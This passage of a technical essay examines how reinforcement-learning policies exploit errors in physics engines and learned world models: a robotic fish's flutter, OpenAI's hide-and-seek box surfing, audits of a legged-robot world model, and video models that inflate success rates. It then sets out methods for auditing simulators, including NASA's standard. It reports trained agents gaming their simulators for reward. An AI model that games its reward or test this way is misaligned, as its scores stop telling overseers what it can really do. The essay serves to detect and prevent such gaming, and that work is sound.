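The team tested the fish in an outdoor pool of about 5.5 by 2.7 metres, with the policy unchanged from the simulator. An overhead camera tracked the fish and the target. The tail beat at about 1.3 Hz with a large, smooth stroke. The fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets, and within 20 cm of 13. In another eight trials the team disturbed the fish, for example by prodding it with a stick, stirring the water or releasing it with a spin. The fish came within 5 cm of the target in five of these trials and within 20 cm in seven.

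The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts do not give a general success rate or show that disturbance helps. The fish missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind it, apparently because it could not turn tightly enough. It reached targets almost directly behind it by making a wide U-turn, although training had not included such targets. It also followed a target that a person moved by hand, but completed a clean figure of eight in only one of ten attempts.

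These results show that a crude water model can be good enough to train a useful policy if the policy stays close to motions for which someone has checked the model. They do not show that the flutter would have failed on the real fish, because Maloney and colleagues never ran an unconstrained policy on it. They write that settling the question would require a controlled test of both kinds of policy. Their simulated comparison was not controlled either, since the policies had trained with different versions of the water model and the motor.

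Such a test could mislead, because the real motor can barely follow a 10 Hz command. An unconstrained policy might therefore fail in the pool even if the water model's thrust were correct at that frequency. To test the water model itself, the team would have to measure thrust while the tail was actually fluttering, perhaps with a stronger motor. Until then, the flutter is a probable exploit. The paper concludes more broadly that a policy will exploit "whatever its simulator cannot distinguish", but adds that its experiments do not prove this.

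### Hide-and-seek and the limits of a simulated world

The best-known exploits by simulated agents come from a game of hide-and-seek. In the OpenAI study *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of spherical agents in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each step, hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

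The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. By about 130 million games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

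This "box surfing" worked because agents in the simulator moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground, and a grabbed box moved with them. A real robot has to push against something. If it stands on a box it is holding and pushes with its feet, it drives the box backwards as hard as it drives itself forwards, so the two stay where they are.

According to Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Hiders also used faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the area, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. In the main experiments, agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside an 18-metre square.

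Endless running, unlike box surfing, needs no false physics. A real player could not surf on a box but could win by running away on an unlimited field, so the fault behind endless running lies in the rules of the game.

Box surfing is good evidence that a long search can find a gap the designers had not noticed. Such a discovery can come late, since training that stopped at 200 million games would have missed this one. The hiders contributed by locking the ramps, which left the seekers without an easier way in.

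The game is much less informative about robots. Nobody meant to build these agents as physical robots, so their scores can't be compared with real performance. Baker and colleagues also count box surfing as one of six stages in the agents' progress. Modelling movement as a force on a floating sphere is a much cruder idealisation than roboticists normally accept. Navigation agents that learned to slide along walls are a more relevant warning for robotics, because their simulators were supposed to prepare them for real buildings.

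## What changes when the simulator is itself a trained model?

The programmers of a physics engine choose its simplifications, and other people can find them in the code. A learned simulator replaces the written equations with a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. If the recordings come from the real robot, they already include the effects of motor lag and play in the gears, so nobody has to model them. But the simulator lacks whatever the recordings leave out, and people can't find those gaps by reading its code.

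A physics engine applies the same law of gravity whether a robot walks or tips over. A network trained as a simulator has only fitted the patterns in its training data, so it extrapolates when a situation is very different from that data. Its idealised assumption is that future situations will resemble the recorded ones. Reinforcement learning makes this assumption less likely to hold because it changes how the robot moves.

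### From recordings to rollouts

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) presents a neural network trained to simulate legged robots, including the four-legged ANYmal D. The robot's state consists of 45 numbers, such as joint angles, joint speeds and body velocity. Fifty times a second, the network reads the last 32 states and motor commands and predicts the next state. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and a series of these predictions is called a rollout.

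During training, the network predicts N = 8 steps in this way, and the training program compares each prediction with the recording:

L = (1/N) Σ αᵏ [ L_o(o′ₖ, oₖ) + L_c(c′ₖ, cₖ) ]

Here oₖ is the recorded state k steps ahead and o′ₖ is the predicted state, while cₖ and c′ₖ are the recorded and predicted ground contacts. L_o and L_c measure the differences, and α sets the weight of later steps. To train a policy, Li and colleagues run 4,096 simulated robots for 100 steps (two seconds) each and compute the reward from the predicted states.

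Small errors can compound over those 100 steps. Suppose that each step adds a new error δ and multiplies the existing error by a factor q. A rollout that starts from a true state then has an error after n steps of

eₙ = δ (1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = δ (qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1)

If q is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. If q is above 1, they grow exponentially. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the Robotic World Model and measured how fast two almost identical rollouts drift apart. In models trained to predict a single step, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second. In models trained on eight of their own steps, it shrank at 0.43 per second. At 50 steps a second, these rates give the following errors:

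| | Trained on one step (q = 1.012) | Trained on eight steps (q = 0.991) |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| After 100 steps (2 s) | 194 | 67 |
| After 368 steps (7.4 s) | about 7,200 | 112 |

*Error from the formula, in multiples of δ.*

The formula gives a worst case because it assumes that all errors add up in the same direction and can grow without limit, whereas a walking robot's joints stay within a limited range. In Singh's measurements of predictions one step ahead, the models trained on one step had 0.86 times the error of the others, but this rose to 2.6 times at 100 steps and 5.4 times at 368. A developer who tested only one step ahead would therefore choose a model that is less accurate over long predictions.

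*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) also compares training on rollouts with teacher forcing, in which the network receives the true recorded state at every step. Each of ten recorded episodes was held out once for testing. At 368 steps, the model trained on rollouts was more accurate on all ten, and the teacher-forced model's error was 5.9 times as large. This confirms the main training claim of Li and colleagues. However, after two seconds the rollout-trained model's predicted position was off by 0.51 m, when the robot had travelled 1.5 m. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 m.

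*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reports a similar reversal at longer range. The paper compares a model trained mostly on 8-step rollouts with one whose training rollouts lengthened, up to 32 steps, as its predictions became more reliable. The first model had a slightly lower error over 32 steps (0.274 against 0.288) but a higher error over 160 steps (0.458 against 0.389).

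### Hardware results

Policies trained in learned simulators can work on real robots. Li and colleagues trained the Robotic World Model, a neural network, on 6 million state transitions from a physics simulator. An episode ended whenever the robot's body touched the ground, and the network learned to predict these endings. Policies trained in the learned simulator then ran on a real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. Li and colleagues report that the robots followed velocity commands and stayed stable under unexpected impacts. They show the runs on video but don't say how many trials they ran or how often the robots fell.

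*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports no falls in ten one-minute trials on each of two four-legged robots, on flat indoor ground. Errors in following the commanded speed were within about 10% of those of a controller trained specifically for each robot.

### A recording without a fall

Li and colleagues released their code, one trained model and a small data file. Singh's rebuild matched the released code exactly in its outputs, losses and gradients before any training, so later differences had to come from the data or the training. The data file contains 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated walking, which is about 0.17% of the data Li and colleagues report using. In it, the robot trots on flat ground, follows about twenty different velocity commands and never falls.

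In an audit, Singh trained policies in three simulators rebuilt from this file, then tested them in a separate physics model of the robot that Singh had built by hand in MuJoCo. The policies fell in all 80 episodes there, while the authors' own policy fell in only 1 of 80. In the learned simulators, however, the same policies fell in at most one of 512 episodes and earned returns of 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the released model earned a simulated return of only 2.1, but it fell in just 10% of its episodes in the physics model.

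The network meant to predict falls had no examples of them in its training data. Even when given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, it predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failing policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the authors' policy. For the policy trained in the released model, the ratio was 1.9.

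This is strong evidence of a simulator exploit, since the policies with the higher simulated scores were the ones that fell. The lack of falls in the recording may not have been the only cause, though. Only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in policy training were close to a recorded one, so the simulators also had to extrapolate to unfamiliar speeds and turns. Separating the causes would require adding falls to the recording, changing nothing else and training again.

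Singh also trained new simulators from scratch on a much broader dataset of 6 million transitions from the physics model, some from policies that fell and some from random motion. Policies still did not learn to walk. But Singh later found two design mistakes. The training gave too little weight to some parts of the state, such as body tilt, and it used only a tenth of the data, and only once. The experiment therefore shows little about what a well-trained simulator could do with recordings of falls.

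### When better predictions give worse policies

One of the simulators trained from scratch had twice as much training as the first, and it predicted more accurately than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the authors' policy in it, the policy fell in 39% of simulated episodes, whereas it never fell in the released model.

| | Released model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
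| Error at 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error at 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error at 100 steps | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error at 368 steps | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Simulated falls of the authors' policy | 0% | 39% |

*Prediction errors on unseen data from the physics model, from Singh's audit.*

Singh then made small changes to the released model, which was known to produce walking policies, by fine-tuning it (briefly training it further) on data from the physics model. This produced 18 altered copies, and Singh trained two or three policies in each. A walking score measured how well the robot followed its commands, with zero for all time after a fall. The authors' policy scored 0.942 and standing still scored 0.069, whereas an earlier measure had ranked two simulators third and fourth of nine although their policies only stood still. A copy failed if at least two of its policies had walking scores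 below 0.15.

| Fine-tuning steps | Original learning rate | One tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 failed | – |
| 20 | 4 of 4 failed | – |
| 80 | 4 of 4 failed | 0 of 2 failed |
| 160 | – | 2 of 2 failed |
| 320 | – | 2 of 2 failed |

*Copies of the released model that failed to produce walking policies, from Singh's audit.*

All 18 copies predicted unseen walking in the physics model more accurately than the released model did, at both one and eight steps, but 13 still failed. Singh doesn't know why. One possible reason is that the test recordings show a competent policy walking, while a policy in training tries many other movements. Fine-tuning can improve predictions of competent walking and worsen predictions of those other movements.

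Choosing by error at one or eight steps would have selected three failing copies. It was better to run the authors' policy inside each simulator and measure either how well it followed its commands or how much the simulator's five internal predictions disagreed. These two measures ranked the simulators in nearly the same order as their policies' walking scores, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, where 1 means the same order. The error at eight steps ranked them partly in reverse, with a correlation of about −0.4.

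This was a secondary test, and the main tests, which compared other checks, were inconclusive. Every simulator in the ranking was derived from the released model, so running the authors' policy may have measured only how much each copy differed from the original. The check also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

One person carried out the audit with AI assistance, and nobody has independently reproduced it. It covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground and involves no hardware. Because training ran on a 2017 laptop, even the policies from the released model were immature, and the two in the main tests fell in 31% and 35% of episodes. The results therefore don't contradict the hardware runs of Li and colleagues, who had far more data. They show that a simulator can pass a test on recorded walking and still be useless for training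 a walking policy.

### A penalty for uncertainty

One way to keep a policy near the recordings is to lower its reward where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave the network five output heads, each of which predicts the next state. The heads tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones, where no recording ties them together. The training program subtracts their disagreement u from the reward r, with a weight λ:

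r̃ = r − λu

With the weight λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided or failed to walk outside it. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, the policy walked. The best value may differ from task to task, and Li and colleagues list the need to tune it as a limitation.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy from recordings of a real ANYmal D and ran it on the robot. The recordings covered about an hour, or 180,000 transitions, and contained no falls, so a lack of falls in the data does not always make a policy fail. They credit the penalty, which discouraged the policy from entering unfamiliar states. But they add that the penalty and the real data were not enough for fully stable learning, partly because the recordings did not show when the feet touched the ground. Adding simulated data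 with that information made training more stable. Singh's small recording gave worse results, even with five heads and a penalty. One policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

The disagreement ranked errors well in Singh's tests of the released model. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, and it was a better guide to error than the number of steps taken. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were smaller than the predicted standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate.

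Singh identifies three reasons why the spread between the heads' predictions understates their error. Even one step ahead, the heads differ from each other by much less than they differ from the truth. They share most of the network, so they also share any mistake made there. The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all the heads, so their separate errors cannot build up. When each head continued from its own prediction instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

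The weight λ can compensate for an estimate that is too small by a constant factor. But in Singh's audit, the factor needed to correct the disagreement grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. A weight chosen for the first step would therefore make the penalty at step 100 almost five times too small for the accumulated error. This may matter less if the penalty only has to reflect the new error at each step, which is how Singh interprets the earlier method that the penalty comes from. Nobody has yet tested this by training policies with a corrected penalty.

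The size of the disagreement also varies between simulators. While the authors' policy walked, the disagreement averaged 0.46 in the released model but 1.08 to 2.04 in the simulators that Singh trained from scratch. With the same λ, the penalty in one of these simulators exceeded the reward for walking, so every further step lowered the total reward and the best strategy was to end the episode at once. Over 2,000 updates, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to one.

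Each head also predicts its own standard deviation σ, which is meant to capture randomness in the robot's motion. The released code trains it by drawing a random prediction around the mean μ and squaring its distance from the recorded value y. On average this gives

E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The result is smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the data are. Li and colleagues took the low values of σ as a sign that the robot's motion contained little randomness, but the formula would push σ towards zero in any case. The penalty does not use σ, so this error did not affect the policies.

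### Video models as test environments

Other learned simulators, called video world models, predict camera images, and developers often use them to test a finished policy without using a real robot. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and at the end a person or another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that testing policies this way preserved their ranking. The model reproduced the robot arm's movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise reports that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are still useful for ranking policies.

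The errors often favour the robot. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the video models tested made tasks such as putting a banana in a box easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a likely mechanism: when the gripper misses an object, a model may generate a video in which the grasp succeeds. It compared predictions with a conventional simulator that supplied the true outcomes. If x is the true success rate, the baseline models predicted on average

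y = 0.919x + 0.087

The baseline models overestimate the success rates of weak policies most. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. This may be because a model trained mostly on successful grasps has little basis for predicting a miss. Singh's simulators had the same problem with falls.

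*ProWorld* (2026) added failed attempts from a detailed physics simulation to its video model's training data, which reduced the inflated success rates. Predicted and real success rates then had a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. *DreamTrue* used a different form of additional training and cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

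Some of these tests are easier than others. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model also learns from failures, reports a correlation of 0.983 with real results for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. But the policies had already produced the action sequences given to its model, so errors in the generated images could not lead them to wrong actions. In *ProWorld*, by contrast, the policy reacted to generated images and robot states. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot, and for successive versions of one policy on a single lifting task.

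These policies were also trained elsewhere, before the video models scored them. A policy trained inside such a model could learn actions that produce false successes. A high correlation for finished policies therefore doesn't show that the model is safe to train in.

### How often policies exploit learned simulators

The three groups that trained policies in versions of the Robotic World Model all report some form of exploitation. In the original work by Li and colleagues, predicted rewards at first exceeded the true ones because the policy exploited small errors in the learned simulator. The gap narrowed as new data from the changing policy corrected those errors. That data came from a physics simulation standing in for the real robot. The simulated robot failed more than 20 times on average during this training, so Li and colleagues considered the method too dangerous to try on hardware.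 Zymla and colleagues report that, in simulation, the uncertainty penalty closed the gap between the rewards a policy earned inside and outside the learned simulator.

None of these groups counted how many of its policies relied on a simulator error. In Singh's test of the 18 fine-tuned copies, 27 of 40 policies failed, but a policy can fail from learning too little as well as from learning to exploit an error. In the ball-tossing experiment by Luo and colleagues, the policy clearly improved only when new real recordings kept correcting the learned simulator.

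## How can a simulator's assumptions be checked against the place of deployment?

A simulator can predict ordinary cases well and still be wrong in the cases that a search favours. An audit therefore has to examine both the simulator and the solution that came out of it. It can proceed in six steps:

1. List the simulator's assumptions.
2. Rank them by how much a solution could gain from each.
3. Measure the real quantity behind the highest-ranked ones, where the solution will be used.
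4. Compare the simulator with measurements that nobody used to fit it.
5. State the validated region.
6. Check whether the final solution stays inside that region.

Robotics teams often take real-world measurements after training. The team with the robotic fish, for example, measured its motor only after the pool tests. In the general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues give, a team trains its policies, evaluates them in the real setting, then adjusts the simulator and retrains. This works if a failed trial has only minor consequences. An audit takes some of the measurements before training.

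### Listing and ranking the assumptions

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues is a useful starting inventory for robots. It sorts the gaps into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Some entries are easy to overlook:

| Feature | Common idealisation | What a solution could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Links and joints | Perfectly rigid, without play | Precise movements under loads that would bend a real arm |
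| Collision shapes | Simplified outlines | Reaching through space that the real object fills |
| People | Preset movements and simple reactions | Pushing ahead because everyone steps aside |
| Depth sensors | No missing or distorted readings | Relying on edges that a real sensor loses |
| Motor electronics | No delay and no current limit | Violent reversals of torque |
| Communication | No delay and no lost messages | Rapid corrections that need fresh data |
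| Starting positions | Exact placement of every object | Movements that work from one position only |

*Idealisations from Aljalbout and colleagues, with invented examples of gains.*

The flat road belongs under asset fidelity, since simulated scenes tend to have clean layouts without irregular terrain. No inventory of assumptions is complete, so the simulator's default settings are a good place to look for more, because somebody chose each value, often to save computing time.

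To rank an assumption, an engineer can build a crude version of the missing feature k and search again. Let J_k be the score with the feature restored, and x₀ the winner of the search without it. The loss from having relied on the assumption is

R_k = max_x J_k(x) − J_k(x₀)

Ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which the engineer changes one input and records how much the output changes, takes less work. But if the design tested is conventional, the assumption can look harmless because that design doesn't depend on it. A low R_k from a short search doesn't show that an assumption is harmless either, because the search may have missed a design that exploits it.

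### Fitting and holding data back

Next, the team measures the real system. In system identification, it fits the simulator's parameters θ to recordings, usually by minimising the squared difference between the recorded and simulated outputs y:

θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ ‖ y_real(t) − y_sim(t; θ) ‖²

The simulator parameters fitted to real data can include delays and control frequencies as well as masses and friction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a recent trend of refitting them with data from each round of real trials.

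A good fit to the recordings proves little, so the team should hold some runs back and test the simulator on those, but the result depends on which runs they choose. Suppose that the drag on a vehicle is 2v + v² newtons at a speed of v m/s, and that the simulator can only model drag as proportional to v. Fitted to speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, the simulator's drag is 2.75v. On held-out runs at the same speeds, this would be within 0.25 N of the real drag. At 4 m/s, however, the simulator predicts 11 N and the real drag is 24 N.

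The fitted coefficient partly compensates for the missing term. If the team had fitted only the runs below 0.5 m/s and held back the faster ones, the simulator's drag would have been 21% too low at 1 m/s, and the team would have seen the error when it checked the held-back runs. Holding back the fastest, heaviest or most unusual runs is therefore better than holding back a random sample.

A similar problem affects the usual measure of a simulator's error. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as

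G_dyn = E_(s,a)~real [ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ]

T is the rule that gives the next state after action a in state s, and D measures how much the simulated and real rules differ. The average is taken over states and actions from the real system. If a policy makes the simulated robot leap or flutter in a way the real robot never has, the average doesn't include those movements. The auditor should therefore take some test motions from the optimised policy, for example by replaying short stretches of its commands on a single motor or leg.

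Tests of single components are safe and precise, but they miss interactions between components. If a 24 V battery has an internal resistance of 0.05 Ω and each motor draws 10 A under load, one motor on a test bench lowers the voltage by 0.5 V, while twelve motors pulling at once lower it by 6 V, a quarter of the total. The robot could therefore fall short of the torque its policy depends on even if every motor passed its own test.

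### Tests with real impacts

Contact needs to be tested in separate experiments because popular physics engines differ most in how they handle impacts and friction. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared the engines Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of a cube tossed onto a table and of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump. They fitted each engine's contact parameters to these recordings, so poor default settings don't explain the remaining errors.

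The engines reproduced impacts without bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce elasticity. For the Cassie robot, they captured most of the motion, but differences between the real robot and its model limited the accuracy.

A search could exploit an error in elasticity. A body that rebounds at a fraction e of its impact speed keeps e² of its energy. If e is 0.5 in reality but 0.7 in the simulator, a simulated hopping robot would keep 49% of its energy at each landing instead of 25%, and hopping would seem to take less energy than it does. An engine could have this error and still pass every test with a cube that lands without bouncing.

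The engines have changed since 2021, so the experiment's method is now more useful than its ranking. A good result for one kind of contact also does not carry over to others. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found that some approximations common in robotics can severely widen the reality gap.

*Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes that an earlier validation of the engine AGX Dynamics used tossed boxes and did not cover impacts between a robot and its surroundings. Its own experiments involve harder cases, such as two arms grabbing an object at speed, where several contacts happen at once. The team gives the robot's controller the velocity that the simulator predicts after the impact, and compares the result with those from deliberately altered velocities. If the prediction is right, the controller should have the least to correct when it uses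 the unaltered value. This tests the prediction as the robot will use it, but covers only the velocity just after impact in the grabs the team tries.

### The validated region

After these comparisons, the team can state the validated region, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls the domain of validation. A region drawn around the tested points can include large untested gaps.

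Suppose a team tests a wheeled robot at up to 3 m/s in a straight line and at up to 2 radians per second while it turns on the spot. A list that gives the tested ranges of speed and turning rate separately would include a turn at both maximums, which nobody tried. The sideways acceleration in that turn would be 6 m/s² (the speed multiplied by the turning rate), but it was zero in every test.

To check the final solution, the auditor logs every state s and action a that it produces in simulation and finds the distance to the nearest validated measurement (sᵢ, aᵢ):

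d(s, a) = minᵢ ‖ W [ (s, a) − (sᵢ, aᵢ) ] ‖

W puts quantities with different units on a common scale, and choosing it takes judgement. The average distance can mislead, because a leap that takes up 2% of a run may account for most of the score. Plotting the distance over time next to the reward is more informative. If most of the reward comes while the solution is far from any measurement, the team can take measurements there, forbid those movements, or test the solution with extra care.

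The distance only covers quantities that the simulator contains. If a simulator doesn't model temperature, the distance can't reflect a change in temperature, and the flat-road car would stay inside any region that an engineer had validated on a smooth test track. The record should therefore also describe the conditions of the measurements, such as the surface, the weather and the length of each run.

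### Energy, momentum and time steps

Some checks need no hardware. A body's energy should never rise by more than its motors' work, but over a whole run friction can hide a violation. Say that the motors do 100 J of work and friction takes away 60 J, so that the robot should end with 40 J. If a numerical error adds 20 J, it ends with 60 J, which is still below 100 J. The auditor should instead balance the account at every time step:

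ε = ΔE − W_motors − W_outside + Q

W_outside is the work done by wind, water or moving ground, and Q is the energy lost to friction, damping and impacts. In an accurate simulation, ε stays close to zero. If ε is repeatedly positive when the robot gains speed, the robot is probably drawing energy from errors in the simulation.

An auditor can check momentum in a similar way. Momentum changes only by the outside force multiplied by the time it acts, so a robot in the air should keep its horizontal speed, apart from the effect of air resistance. This check would have caught the box surfing in hide-and-seek, provided the auditor counted only forces with a physical source and left out the force the agents applied to themselves.

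The assumptions of a flat road, a motor that cannot overheat and a friction coefficient that is too high all pass both checks, because none of them breaks a conservation law.

The auditor can also rerun the same solution with a shorter time step, keeping the controller's update rate fixed. Suppose a simulated swimmer covers 10 m with a step of 0.01 s, 6 m with 0.005 s and 4 m with 0.0025 s. Each halving of the step reduces the distance by half as much as the one before, so the distance is approaching 2 m, and 8 m of the original 10 m came from the time step. This test finds only errors that depend on the step, so it could miss a fault such as the fixed threshold that made PhysX discard small triangles.

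### Second engines and restored features

Running the solution in a second engine brings in different code and often a different contact model. With the same scoring rule in both engines, the difference between the scores is the difference between the errors:

J₁(x) − J₂(x) = e₁(x) − e₂(x)

Subtracting one engine's score from the other's cancels out the real score and any error that the two engines share. If both engines assume rigid bodies, full batteries and flat floors, their agreement is no evidence about those assumptions.

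The test can also raise false alarms. A sound policy may fail in the second engine because someone converted the motor settings badly or the friction parameters mean different things in the two engines. The auditor should therefore also run the runner-up and a conventional controller. If all of them do worse, the conversion is the likely cause, but if only the winner fails, it probably depended on a quirk of the engine it trained in.

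Restoring omitted features to the simulator one at a time can identify the assumption an exploit depends on. But some exploits fail only when two features are restored together. The car with springs but no damper, for example, fails only when the simulator has both a wavy road and a varying speed. With 20 features, testing every pair takes 190 tests, compared with 20 for testing each feature alone.

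A quicker approach is to restore all the features at once. If the solution keeps its lead, there is no need to test them one by one. If it doesn't, the auditor can switch off half of them and test again, which narrows down the cause in a few runs when one or two features are responsible. In either case, the auditor should repeat the search in the corrected simulator, since the optimiser may find another exploit there.

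### Searching for faults on purpose

The process that causes exploits can also find them in advance. Instead of the task score, the optimiser receives a score for exposing a fault. It could maximise the unexplained energy Σε, the overlap between solid objects, or the lead that one simulator gives a candidate over another:

max_x [ J₁(x) − J₂(x) ]

Random sampling is a weak alternative to a directed search. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so a random sample will seldom include a precise sequence of movements. A directed search can improve on near misses. The third score favours errors that would help a candidate, whereas a search for overlap alone may return hundreds of faults that no sensible solution would come near.

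The team can keep each fault as a test case and rerun it after every change to the simulator. A search that finds no faults does not prove that the simulator has none. The search can find only what its score measures, so an optimiser scored on physically impossible energy gains will never reveal a missing pothole. The search also needs about as many trials as the later training, because a policy trained over a hundred million trials may exploit a fault that ten thousand trials missed.

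### Auditing the flat road

The invented car's simulator assumes that the road's height is zero everywhere. Engineers measure the real height with a profiler, a vehicle with a laser that measures the distance to the road and an accelerometer that tracks the vehicle's movement. Combining the two measurements gives the road's profile.

ISO 8608, the international standard for reporting such profiles, describes a road by how much height variation it contains at each spatial frequency n, in cycles per metre:

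G(n) = G(n₀) (n/n₀)⁻², with n₀ = 0.1 cycles per metre

The value at n₀, which corresponds to a wave 10 m long, determines the road's class, from A (the smoothest) to H. At a speed V, a wave with spatial frequency n arrives at the wheels with the frequency f = nV. With this formula, the vertical velocity of the surface under the wheels has the same power at every frequency:

G_v = 4π² G(n₀) n₀² V

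The acceleration of the body then follows from

a² = G_v ∫ (2πf)² |H(f)|² df

where H is the ratio X/Y from the suspension formula, or 1 for a car without a suspension. A random road has no fixed peak, so a is now the root-mean-square acceleration, a kind of average. The table takes V = 20 m/s and counts frequencies up to 10 Hz, which means waves at least 2 m long.

| Class | G(n₀), range (centre), in 10⁻⁶ m³ | No suspension | 1 Hz suspension, ζ = 0.3 |
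|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 32 (16) | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| B | 32–128 (64) | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 128–512 (256) | 5.2 | 0.73 |
| D | 512–2,048 (1,024) | 10.3 | 1.5 |

*Root-mean-square acceleration of the body in m/s², calculated for the centre of each class. On classes C and D the car without a suspension would repeatedly leave the ground, so those values are rough.*

Switching the simulated road from flat to class C adds 5.2 m/s² to the optimised car's acceleration but only 0.73 m/s² to a conventional car's, so an engineer who tested only the conventional car might think the flat road was a harmless simplification.

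The score also subtracts 1.2 points for the weight of the suspension. At the centre of class A, the car without a suspension scores −1.29 and the car with one scores −1.38, so removing the suspension is still the better choice. The ranking reverses when G(n₀) exceeds about 19 × 10⁻⁶ m³, which is still within class A. A rough estimate of G(n₀) is therefore enough on a class C road, but on a very smooth private track the engineer needs a careful survey, and the choice also depends on how heavily comfort counts in the score.

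To test the corrected simulator, the engineer can fit G(n₀) to some stretches of road, predict the body's acceleration on others, and compare the predictions with accelerometer readings from a real car. The simulator's new road also makes the undamped car resonate at any speed, because some wave always arrives at 1 Hz. At 20 m/s, that wave is 20 m long. The simulator still needs a limit on spring travel, because without one it would favour a very soft spring. At a natural frequency of 0.25 Hz, the acceleration on a class C road is only 0.15 m/s².

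The roughness class is itself an idealisation. Simulators commonly generate a road of a given class by adding up waves with random phases φᵢ:

y(x) = Σ √(2 G(nᵢ) Δn) cos(2π nᵢ x + φᵢ)

The generated roads have their roughness spread evenly along their length. A real road with the same G(n₀) might be smooth for 100 m and then have a pothole. An optimiser could give the car just enough spring travel for the generated roads, and the springs would hit their stops in the first pothole. A single track also leaves out the height difference between the left and right wheels, which makes a car roll. The engineer should therefore keep some raw profiles of both wheel tracks from the roads where the car will run and use them for the final test.

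### NASA's standard

Several official procedures cover parts of such an audit. NASA first developed its standard for simulations in response to a report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements. It applies to simulations that support decisions that may significantly affect human safety or mission success.

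Under NASA's requirements, developers must record the simulator's assumptions, the reasons for them and their consequences for the intended use. They must also record the simulator's limits and its domain of validation. Anyone who uses the simulator outside that domain must attach a warning stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

The standard grades the evidence for validation on a suggested scale from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4:

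| Level | Compared with | Tested conditions | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | Span the whole range of operation | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | Span a significant part of the range | All important ones |
| 2 | A representative system | Lie within the range | Some important ones |
| 1 | No measurements, only a check of the concept | – | – |

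*Simplified from NASA's standard. At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that meets the same level can replace the measurements.*

A flat-road simulator checked only on a smooth test track should not score above level 2, but NASA does not impose a minimum level. Project managers name the people responsible for the assessments, and a delegated Technical Authority oversees the main outcomes. Decision makers receive the levels, warnings and estimated uncertainty, and judge how far to rely on the simulation.

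None of the 43 requirements distinguishes a design that an optimiser found from one that an engineer proposed. NASA's scale for a simulation's influence comes closest. Influence is highest, or "controlling", when there are no data from the real system, a similar system or another simulation. An unusual design from an optimiser would often lack all three, so managers could treat it as a high-risk use. They would still need to check separately whether the design's score depends on an error. NASA (2026) approved a new handbook in February that adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

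### Medical devices

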